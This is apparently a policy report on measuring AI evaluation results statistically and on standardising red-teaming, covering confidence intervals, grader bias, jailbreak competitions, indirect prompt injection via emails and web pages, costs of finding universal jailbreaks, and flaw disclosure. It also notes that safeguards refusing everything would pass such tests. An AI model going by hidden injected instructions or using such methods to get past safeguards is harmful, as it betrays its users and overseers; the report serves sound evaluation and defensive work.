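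Suppose a model takes a 200-item test many times, always solving the same 120 items and failing the other 80. Its benchmark accuracy is 60% with no uncertainty, but its generalised accuracy is still uncertain because another 200 items of the same kind might have included more that it could solve.

A regulator worried about misuse needs to know a model's generalised accuracy, because criminals will attack systems that were not in the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower questions, such as whether a hosting company is running the same version of a model that the developer tested. Generalising from a benchmark assumes that its items resemble a random sample of the tasks the result is meant to cover, but designers rarely choose items at random. A confidence interval also can't correct for a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

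### NIST's statistical model

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of regression well established in other fields. A simple version starts from the item response formula that educational testers use to link tests, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty. The GLMM also treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. After estimating how widely difficulty varies, the evaluator can average the predicted chance of a correct answer over that range to get the generalised accuracy.

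Repeated attempts let the evaluator separate difficulty from chance. A model that attempts two questions ten times each can average 60% in different ways. If it solves one question every time and the other only twice, the questions probably differ in difficulty for that model. If it solves each question six times, the variation is mostly chance.

NIST applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the results didn't show that it was better at such questions in general.

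The GLMM also provided information about the tests themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the AI models found the questions. On two tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83%, but their results varied in different ways. On the first task, word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, judging whether arguments were logically valid, the questions were more similar in difficulty but the models' answers to each one varied more.

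The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. A typical GLMM assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that, once ability and difficulty are known, one answer doesn't help predict another. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that Keller and colleagues analysed only right-or-wrong scores and acknowledged that very small benchmarks limit what such methods can do. A standard could reasonably accept a simple average with a correct interval, and let evaluators use a GLMM if they disclose its assumptions.

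### How wide the interval is

If a test has n independent items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. For a score of 60% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the interval is 60% ± 6.8 points. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many items.

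Test items are often not independent. A hacking test might include five tasks on each of 40 simulated servers, and a model that solves one task on a server will tend to solve the others on it too. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the items were independent. The interval widens by a factor of √2.2, to about ±10 points, and the 200 items provide only as much information as 91 independent ones.

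*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a larger effect in real data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

Repeated attempts at one task also form a group, like the five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's main hacking suite. For a score of 60%, treating the 355 attempts as independent would give an interval of ±5 points. If all five attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the correct interval would be ±11 points. The actual interval is between these two, depending on how much outcomes vary across attempts at the same task.

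Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. The correct intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

### Comparing two models

Suppose last year's model truly solves 60% of hacking tasks and this year's solves 65%. An agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal. If each model takes its own random sample of items, the number needed per model is

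(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

With 200 items per model, the power would be only about 18%, so the test would miss a five-point rise more than four times in five. A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" from the previous version on the basis of such a test. Before accepting that nothing has changed, an agency should therefore ask what size of difference the test could have detected.

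Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones, because the evaluator can compare the models question by question, and questions that are hard for both no longer add noise. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 735 questions are enough. Miller calls this a "free" improvement and recommends it wherever practical. Using somewhat different assumptions, Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

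Long agent tasks are too expensive to write by the thousand, but running each one several times makes the result more certain, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would add little, because the differences between questions remain. Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise, because this can change the score and even widen the confidence interval.

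### One success or every success

Evaluators who run a test repeatedly also have to decide what counts as success. One measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, pass@10 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and pass@50 is 92%. A regulator concerned with misuse needs pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts an attacker could make. This applies only if the attacker can recognise a success, as a hacker usually can.

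A hospital that relies on an agent needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed on every one of k attempts, which is sometimes written pass^k. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 60% chance of completing 10 tasks without a failure and an 8% chance of completing 50. It could therefore score very well under a more lenient rule and still be too unreliable for the hospital to use.

Evaluators have to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, separately for each task and then average the results. If a model scores 5% because it always solves five tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest, ten attempts per task still give 5%. Rare successes are also easy to miss. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt at a task will fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, and the evaluator would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.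 Ten failed attempts are therefore poor evidence that an attacker with 50 attempts would fail.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing the pass@k measure with estimated success rates and uncertainty intervals. On mathematics contests, this method ranked models more stably from fewer samples. A regulator would still have to convert the success rate into the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds.

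The most developed proposal for reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton work behind the comment to NIST on AI 800-2. It defines four dimensions: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limits on how much harm a failure does. The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail on purpose.

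One of their measures distinguishes between agents that have the same average success rate. They score the consistency of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks scores 1. An agent with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.16 over a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.33 on average, because some tasks come out all successes or all failures by luck. Agencies should therefore compare these scores only when the number of runs per task is the same.

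Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many could fail when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Recent models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately than earlier ones, but on the general-assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

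Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A regulator should likewise report the worst failures separately. The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and 26 tasks are too few to detect small differences between models. The results support requiring repeated runs, but not yet setting a numerical pass mark for reliability.

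### Graders that make mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that the marking is correct. For free-text answers, the marker is often another language model, and AISI's *LLM judges on trial* reports evidence that such markers can favour longer answers, certain styles and models from their own family. A larger test narrows the interval around the score but doesn't correct the error these biases cause.

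An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the average score. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the true success rate is t, the grader will pass 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) of all answers. For an observed score of 60%, t is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 57%. The correction is much larger for weak models, since an observed 30% means a true rate of about 14%. Uncorrected scores would also understate a trend, because a real improvement of ten points would appear as seven.

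*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction and accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, which the evaluator has to estimate from answers that people have also marked. Suppose the 60% comes from 200 test answers, and the error rates come from another 200 answers, of which people marked 100 right and 100 wrong. The paper's formula then gives about 57% ± 12 points, nearly twice the width of the naive interval.

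The correction can fail badly if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models are each right half the time, but the grader passes 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 35% of the second's because the second writes more fluently. The raw scores are 55% and 62.5%. Applying the first model's error rates to both gives 50% and about 61%, which widens the apparent gap from 7.5 points to about 11 even though the models are equally accurate.

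Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, presents a case study of two models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler measured grader quality as the share of right answers passed plus the share of wrong answers failed, minus 1, so a useless grader scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On the biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Applying the same correction for grader error to both models produced a confident result that the better model was worse.

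Arawjo found that it is not enough to defend automated grading by showing that the grader usually agrees with people, as many researchers do. With many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the grader's bias from a sample of answers marked by people and corrects the final result for it. Arawjo's software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. An agency should also have people mark a random sample of answers from every model it compares, to check whether the grader is biased toward some of them.

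### AISI's tools for small and expensive tests

AISI has released HiBayES, software for tests with few runs, which analyses results in layers: attempts within tasks, tasks within subjects, and subjects within a model's overall ability. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains that estimates for a subject with little data also use data from the other subjects, which keeps them stable even with fewer than 20 data points.

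In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The layered analysis estimates overall performance at about midway between the two subject scores, with a wide interval.

The analysis needs a prior, which is an assumption, stated before the data come in, about which values are plausible. Critics object that this choice is subjective, and Luettgau and colleagues reply that an explicit assumption can at least be challenged. That is fair, but a prior affects the result most when data are scarce, which is also when an agency would most want to use the analysis. The agency should ask for the result under more than one reasonable prior.

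A second tool, optstop, stops testing once further runs would add little. Under the two rules in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, runs end when the interval is narrow enough or when it has stopped changing. In AISI's trials, this cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% without changing the overall conclusions. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* reports that those figures come from a design with 200 items and ten repeats of each, and that savings depend on the design. An agency running each of 71 tasks five times would probably save less.

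Early stopping is dangerous if the evaluator can choose when to stop. Someone who kept testing until the score dipped below a legal threshold would clear some models by luck. The optstop rules depend on the interval, not on whether the score is above or below a threshold, and the software records every decision. It also requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, since one rare success may be the most important finding. Agencies can first run it in "shadow mode", which completes the full test and reports what early stopping would have saved.

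### What a published result should contain

No finished official guide settles how to report results. The table combines some inferences with recommendations from Miller, Keller and colleagues, Fiedler, and the Princeton researchers. The example is invented.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score refers to | Ability on hacking tasks of this kind, not only on these items |
| Numbers of items, groups and attempts | 200 items in 40 groups of five; ten attempts at each |
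| Score, interval and method | 60% per attempt; 95% interval 50–70%, adjusted for groups |
| Scoring rule | Average success per attempt, with pass@10 and the rate of ten successes in ten given separately |
| Comparison with earlier models | 5 points above last year's model on the same items; interval −3 to +13 |
| Grader errors | Error rates for each model, with the number of answers people marked |
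| Planned size and stopping rule | Set before testing; no early stopping |
| Results for each item | Listed by number if the questions are secret |

The last row lets other people check the interval and make paired comparisons with later models. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* also asks evaluators to publish how much results vary between runs of each task, and to say whether a claim concerns an agent working alone or one whose work a person checks. A 90% success rate may be adequate if a person checks the work but far too low if the agent works alone.

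The law also has to specify what happens when an interval includes the threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that, with a threshold of 25%, it makes little sense to call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky. One solution for dangerous abilities is to apply the extra duties unless the whole interval lies below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model scores 55%. On 50 independent items, the interval reaches 69%, so the duties apply, but on 1,000 items it reaches only 58%, so they don't. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test. If the duties applied only when the whole interval lay above the threshold, a developer could avoid them by running a test so small that the interval included the threshold.

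## Red-teaming safeguards to a common standard

A confidence interval describes how often a model succeeds across a set of tasks, but safeguards have to hold against people searching for a single gap. In the hospital example, the ministry has measured how well a model can hack with its safeguards removed. It now needs to know how hard it would be for a criminal to get the same help from the public version. The usual way to find out is red-teaming.

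Safeguards can nearly always be broken, so a standard has to measure how much effort that takes, and from what kind of attacker. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

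### From war games to AI

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace red-teaming back hundreds of years to military and religious practice. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed it for exercises that model an adversary and map the weaknesses it could exploit. Red-teaming reached AI policy in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned it eight times and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed it among the practices AI companies might adopt.

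The military exercise had a known enemy, but the executive order's definition of red-teaming covered discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and misuse, so almost any search for faults could qualify. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some organisers picked specialists, some used crowd workers or visitors to a live event, and some used language models as attackers. One exercise looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. People with short time slots tended to repeat attacks that worked easily, which could leave harder areas untested. Only three of the six organisers published any examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and one of those released all 38,961 of its attacks.

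Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". A company could give ten contractors an afternoon with its chatbot, fix what they found, and truthfully announce that it had red-teamed the product. An outsider could not tell this from six weeks of work by specialists. The researchers propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, such as how much risk is acceptable, whether the team's resources match a real adversary's, and who must fix what the team finds. An organiser who publishes the answers, and defines failure before the attacks begin, is much harder to accuse of running the exercise for appearances.

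Standardising red-teaming has drawbacks, though. Feffer and colleagues also cite an older warning from security research that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may make people share less about weaknesses. A developer whose release date depends on a clean result also has a reason to hire a weak team. These are strong objections to a simple pass mark, but much weaker ones to a standard that fixes the conditions and the reporting while leaving the attackers free to choose their methods.

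### What the test plan has to settle

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, is the nearest thing to an official procedure. Under it, a developer first turns its policies into requirements. For example, a rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent specified kinds of attackers from using the model to carry them out. The developer then lists its safeguards, including any that keep dangerous people off the system and any that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next it gathers evidence from red-teaming and other tests, and has third parties produce or assess some of it. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

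AISI leaves the details to each developer. A monitoring regime would have to specify them, so that two teams testing the same model get comparable results. The table uses invented figures to show what a plan for the hospital test might contain.

| What to fix | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| System and safeguards | The public chat service, one named version, all filters on, no changes for four weeks |
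| Harm | Usable help with breaking into a hospital network |
| Attackers | Five outside specialists who know which filters are in use; 40 hours and $5,000 of model use each |
| Test for success | Usable answers to at least 54 of 72 secret requests, with people checking the automatic grader |
| Stopping rule | Each specialist stops at a first success or after 40 hours |
| Findings | The developer hears within a day; the ministry publishes results and hours after the repair, or after 90 days at the latest |
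| Retest | Ten runs of each successful attack, then 40 hours of new attempts |

Red-teaming has to test the whole product. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues for this over the common practice of attacking the model alone, since a filter outside the model may catch what the model lets through. How users access the system also matters. AISI found open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, particularly hard to protect because users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any filters.

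The result of a red-teaming test can depend on which harm is tested. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group FAR.AI tested the leading models from four companies in July 2026. The group prepared 1,500 attacks and tried them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons, and about hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it produced usable help with at least 75% of the requests in one of these fields. Using attacks assembled at random, the group found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. In chemistry, it estimated that an attacker with its tools would spend about $102 to find one for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who had run this search only on biology would have rated all four models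 the same.

For less clear-cut harms, someone must first decide what counts as bad behaviour. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) criticises most exercises for leaving this decision to the organisers, and asks whether the public is protected or merely used as a resource.

Automatic graders also disagree about what counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that six widely used graders apply different definitions, which makes results from different studies hard to compare. Timm and colleagues had people check 600 of their own grader's decisions. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. They can't have been spread quite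 that evenly, because ten attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, cleared the bar in biology. But some of the safeguards' apparent strength in biology may be due to grader error, and a careful team would have people reread the attacks that narrowly failed.

A model that refused every request would pass any of these tests, so the plan should also measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests, such as a hospital technician's question about how to close a security hole.

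### Choosing the attackers

An in-house team knows how the safeguards work and can get a fault repaired the same day. But it belongs to the company that wants to release the product, and it may share the designers' assumptions about what an attacker would try. Outside teams avoid these problems but often get less access, which is an issue for all third-party testing. It makes sense for the in-house team to test first and clear out the easy faults, so that outside teams can concentrate on the rest.

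Public competitions bring in far more people than any company could hire. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while acting as agents in simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) records more than 62,000 successes, and every model broke its rules in every category of misbehaviour the organisers had targeted. Software judged the entries, and experts from AISI were available to hear appeals. The success rate depends on how it is defined. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%, while the organisers divided by user sessions and report an average of 12.7%.

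A later competition tested whether hostile instructions hidden in an email, web page or file could make an agent do something harmful without telling its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers warn against treating these rates as the risk in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually have a harder time. But an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day can suffer many successful attacks even at a low success rate.

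The number of participants is a poor measure of how hard a model was tested, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers found five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of them a single person had written every example. A standard should therefore specify hours of skilled work rather than a number of participants. Competitions also suit only some harms, because a government can reasonably invite the public to trick a simulated shopping assistant but not to collect instructions for making a nerve agent.

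FAR.AI's tests allow a direct comparison between automated search and human judgement. Software put together 1,000 attacks at random from a list of 67 components, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same list.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
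| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks did far better than the random ones, but across the two vulnerable models, the fields where random attacks did well were nearly always those where the expert's did well too. An agency could therefore use cheap automated search to find where safeguards are weak, repeating it whenever a developer updates a model, and then pay experts to measure how weak they are.

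Both sets of attacks were fixed in advance, so the four models can be compared. But a fixed set becomes outdated. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to their target have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Results also depend on which models the attacks were collected from. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the attacks that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A set collected from weak models would therefore make a strong one look almost invulnerable. The organisers now hold the competition repeatedly, with new scenarios and current models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

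Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, mainly because of the cost, and they present their test as a minimum standard. Failing it shows that a developer has not adopted defences that its competitors already use. Passing it, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, shows only that a model resists common, ready-made attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is why a government needs an open-ended search for attacks as well as the fixed set. The announcement came before the release of those two models, so it doesn't show that they are vulnerable.

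### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose the ministry's team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 successes in a million attempts. In general, no successes in n attempts gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so the team would need about three million attempts without a success to get the bound down to one in a million.

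In the competition, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, a team that made only 300 attempts would have a 22% chance of seeing them all fail, and might report that the model was secure.

Even the 1% bound is too low, because it assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones are not. If the team's 300 attempts were minor variations on ten ideas, they might provide little more evidence than ten attempts, for which the bound is 26%. Timm and colleagues came closer to independence by drawing their 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations. For the two models with no successes, the bound is about 0.3%, so up to 300,000 in every 100 million attacks could still work.

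The more serious problem is that the formula assumes a constant chance of success, while attackers learn from each refusal and try something better. In the competition on hidden instructions, held in late 2025, successes against several models began to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found methods they could reuse. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 competition late, and the organisers caution that this may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because participants had already had weeks of practice. Attackers also copy one another. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, everyone else's chance of success can jump from under 1% to 75% or more, and testers could not have predicted this from earlier failures, however many there were.

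### Hours to the first success

Because attackers learn, the time a skilled person takes to succeed for the first time may be more informative than success rates. AISI measured this for two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model, while the later one took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new universal jailbreak. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well once found, so success rates alone would not have shown the roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed.

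That comparison covers two models and one harm, biological misuse, which developers guard against better than most other harms. AISI found much less progress on other harms and at some other developers. More capable models also did not reliably have stronger safeguards. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from the spring 2025 competition. Most of the variation seems to come from how much effort a company puts into its defences, so a regulator can't assume that the next model will be safer than the last.

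Measurements of how long a jailbreak takes should account for the attackers who fail. Suppose three of the ministry's five specialists succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and the other two give up at the 40-hour limit. The average for those who succeeded is about 17 hours, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they were because it ignores 80 hours of failed work. The median for all five is 31 hours. But if one success is enough to put a jailbreak on the internet, the fastest time, 6 hours, matters most. The fastest time tends to fall as more people take part, so a standard would have to fix the size of the team and require testers to publish all five specialists' times.

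Estimates of effort also go out of date. AISI got its result in 10 minutes because someone else had already found and published the weakness. The seven-hour jailbreak would take minutes to use if it leaked. A report should therefore give the date of the test and what the attackers knew at the start.

When software searches for jailbreaks, testers can measure the effort in dollars instead of hours, but the result depends on how they assume an attacker would search. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to Grok 4.5 would cost $206 if the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests, and $954 if the attacker runs the full test on every candidate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are $581 and about $6,200. Grok is cheaper to break either way, so such figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. For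 the two models that resisted every attack, the researchers give a lower bound of about $14,200, which applies only to someone using the same tools and the same kind of search.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) proposes using estimates of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The number of hours means little until someone works out which attackers would be willing to spend that long.

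### The unfinished ISO standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun work on a common method for red-teaming AI. ISO registered the project, TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025. It is meant to cover definitions, choice of objectives, planning, execution and reporting for every type of AI system. The project's entry shows no progress since it was registered, and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as an approved work item, an early stage at which there is no published text.

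A related project, TS 42119-8, is a little further along. Singapore proposed it, and it covers benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. ISO records that a working group has prepared a draft, though it builds on the unfinished red-teaming document. The same series includes a published overview of AI testing, ISO (2025), which applies general software-testing standards to AI and is not a red-teaming method.

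In late 2025 the European standards body ETSI also published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI, EN 304 223. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* (2026) interprets them as strong support for security testing and for systems that handle reported flaws. HackerOne runs a platform for those services, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

By its own description, the ISO project is guidance that applies to any technology, so it is unlikely to specify hours, budgets or pass marks. A government that wants comparable results soon will have to set those itself. AISI's five steps and the FAR.AI minimum are reasonable starting points, as long as officials revise the attack set often.

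### Reporting flaws

A red team that finds a universal jailbreak has to report it to the people who can fix it without making it public. Software companies have long used disclosure programmes, which give outsiders a place to report flaws, and bug bounties, which pay for the reports. In 2023 the UK government suggested that AI companies do the same for jailbreaks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI gave more detailed advice in September 2025, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A disclosure programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what success looks like. The company should look for weaknesses and address them before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier. The two bodies add that having a programme does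 not automatically make a model safer, so a company cannot show that its model is safe just by pointing to one.

Unlike an ordinary software flaw, the same jailbreak often works on several companies' products, so telling only the developer whose model was tested would leave the others exposed. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave AISI and CAISI the full data. They published only 95 attacks, all against Qwen, that had failed on every closed model. FAR.AI sent its unredacted report to the companies before publication and offers it to governments and established researchers on request. A regime could make one government body responsible for passing each finding to every developer it affects. For open-weight models, this would help only future versions, since a developer can't recall or repair copies people have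 already downloaded.

After a repair, the team should rerun the attack several times, because an attack can fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, although nobody had deliberately fixed anything. If an attack works half the time, one failed rerun is weak evidence of a repair, but five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time without one. The team should also try new variations of the attack, because a developer can block its exact wording and leave the underlying weakness in place.

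### Protection for outside researchers

People who test models without an invitation take a personal risk. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but many terms of service still prohibited safety research, so a researcher could lose an account or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a commitment not to punish good-faith research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that policymakers should prioritise a safe harbour because it would increase the number, variety and independence of people testing AI systems.

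Existing protections for researchers are partial. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, CyberScoop reports. Companies can still close a researcher's account, and it is unclear how far the policy covers research on harmful answers rather than break-ins. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a framework intended to fill the gap by giving researchers clear authorisation and legal protection, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). As an industry framework, it helps only where a company agrees to it.

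A legal safe harbour would be harder to write for the most dangerous subjects. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent sends the same messages as a terrorist and gets the same answers. A law could require researchers to register before testing weapons-related safeguards, store the model's answers securely, and report their findings within a few days. A public body would be a better choice to run the register than the companies, which could keep out their critics. For most other subjects, such as bias or bad medical advice, the answers are not dangerous to hold, and a rule against suspending or suing people who report problems promptly would probably be enough.

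## Judging risk from capability results

The health ministry's agent solved 58% of the unseen hacking tasks, and the fastest outside specialist took six hours to get comparable help from the public version. From these results, the ministry can't say how many more hospitals will be attacked because this model exists. That depends on how many criminals try, what else stops them and how well hospitals defend themselves, and the tests measured none of these.

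### From a threat model to the remaining risk

An agency starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and by what steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI companies. The threats the policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Suppose the ministry is worried about extortion. Each year 50 criminal groups attack hospitals, and each has to break in, spread through the network, and avoid the defenders for long enough to do damage. If they manage these steps 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, 2% of attacks succeed, or one a year. A model that raises the first figure to 80% doubles successful attacks to two a year. But if the model also makes attacks so easy that 500 groups try, 20 will succeed. Safeguards that turn away nine in ten of the newcomers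 would cut this to about four.

The ministry's test on its replica network covers only the first two steps. It includes no defenders, and nobody can learn how many criminals there are by testing a model. AI help also matters much less at a step that most attackers already manage, since a 90% success rate has little room to rise. The agency therefore needs a different kind of evidence for each link between the threat and the remaining risk. Most of the table below is inference from how evaluators work.

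| Link | What the agency has to establish | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who would do what harm, and how | Past crimes, intelligence, specialists' judgement |
| Step that AI might ease | Where attackers now fail | Histories of failed attempts; trials that record where novices get stuck |
| Test of that step | How much the model helps | Simulated attacks, or people working with and without the model |
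| Capability threshold | The result at which extra duties begin | An argument linking that amount of help to an amount of harm, written before the test |
| Safeguards | How many attackers still get help | Red-teaming; a check on whether a freely available model offers the same help |
| Remaining risk | Likely harm compared with a world without the model | Estimates of attempts, defences and damage; incident records |

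Biological and hacking risks need different tests. A model can attack a simulated network by itself, so an evaluator can observe most of the attack. In biology, a person usually has to do the physical work, and nobody can ethically test the whole process, so evaluators have to use substitutes. The results vary greatly depending on which substitute they choose.

### Biology: from questions to the laboratory

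Knowledge tests are the cheapest substitute. UK AISI keeps a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38%. Models first exceeded that score in 2024, and by late 2025 they exceeded it by up to 60%.

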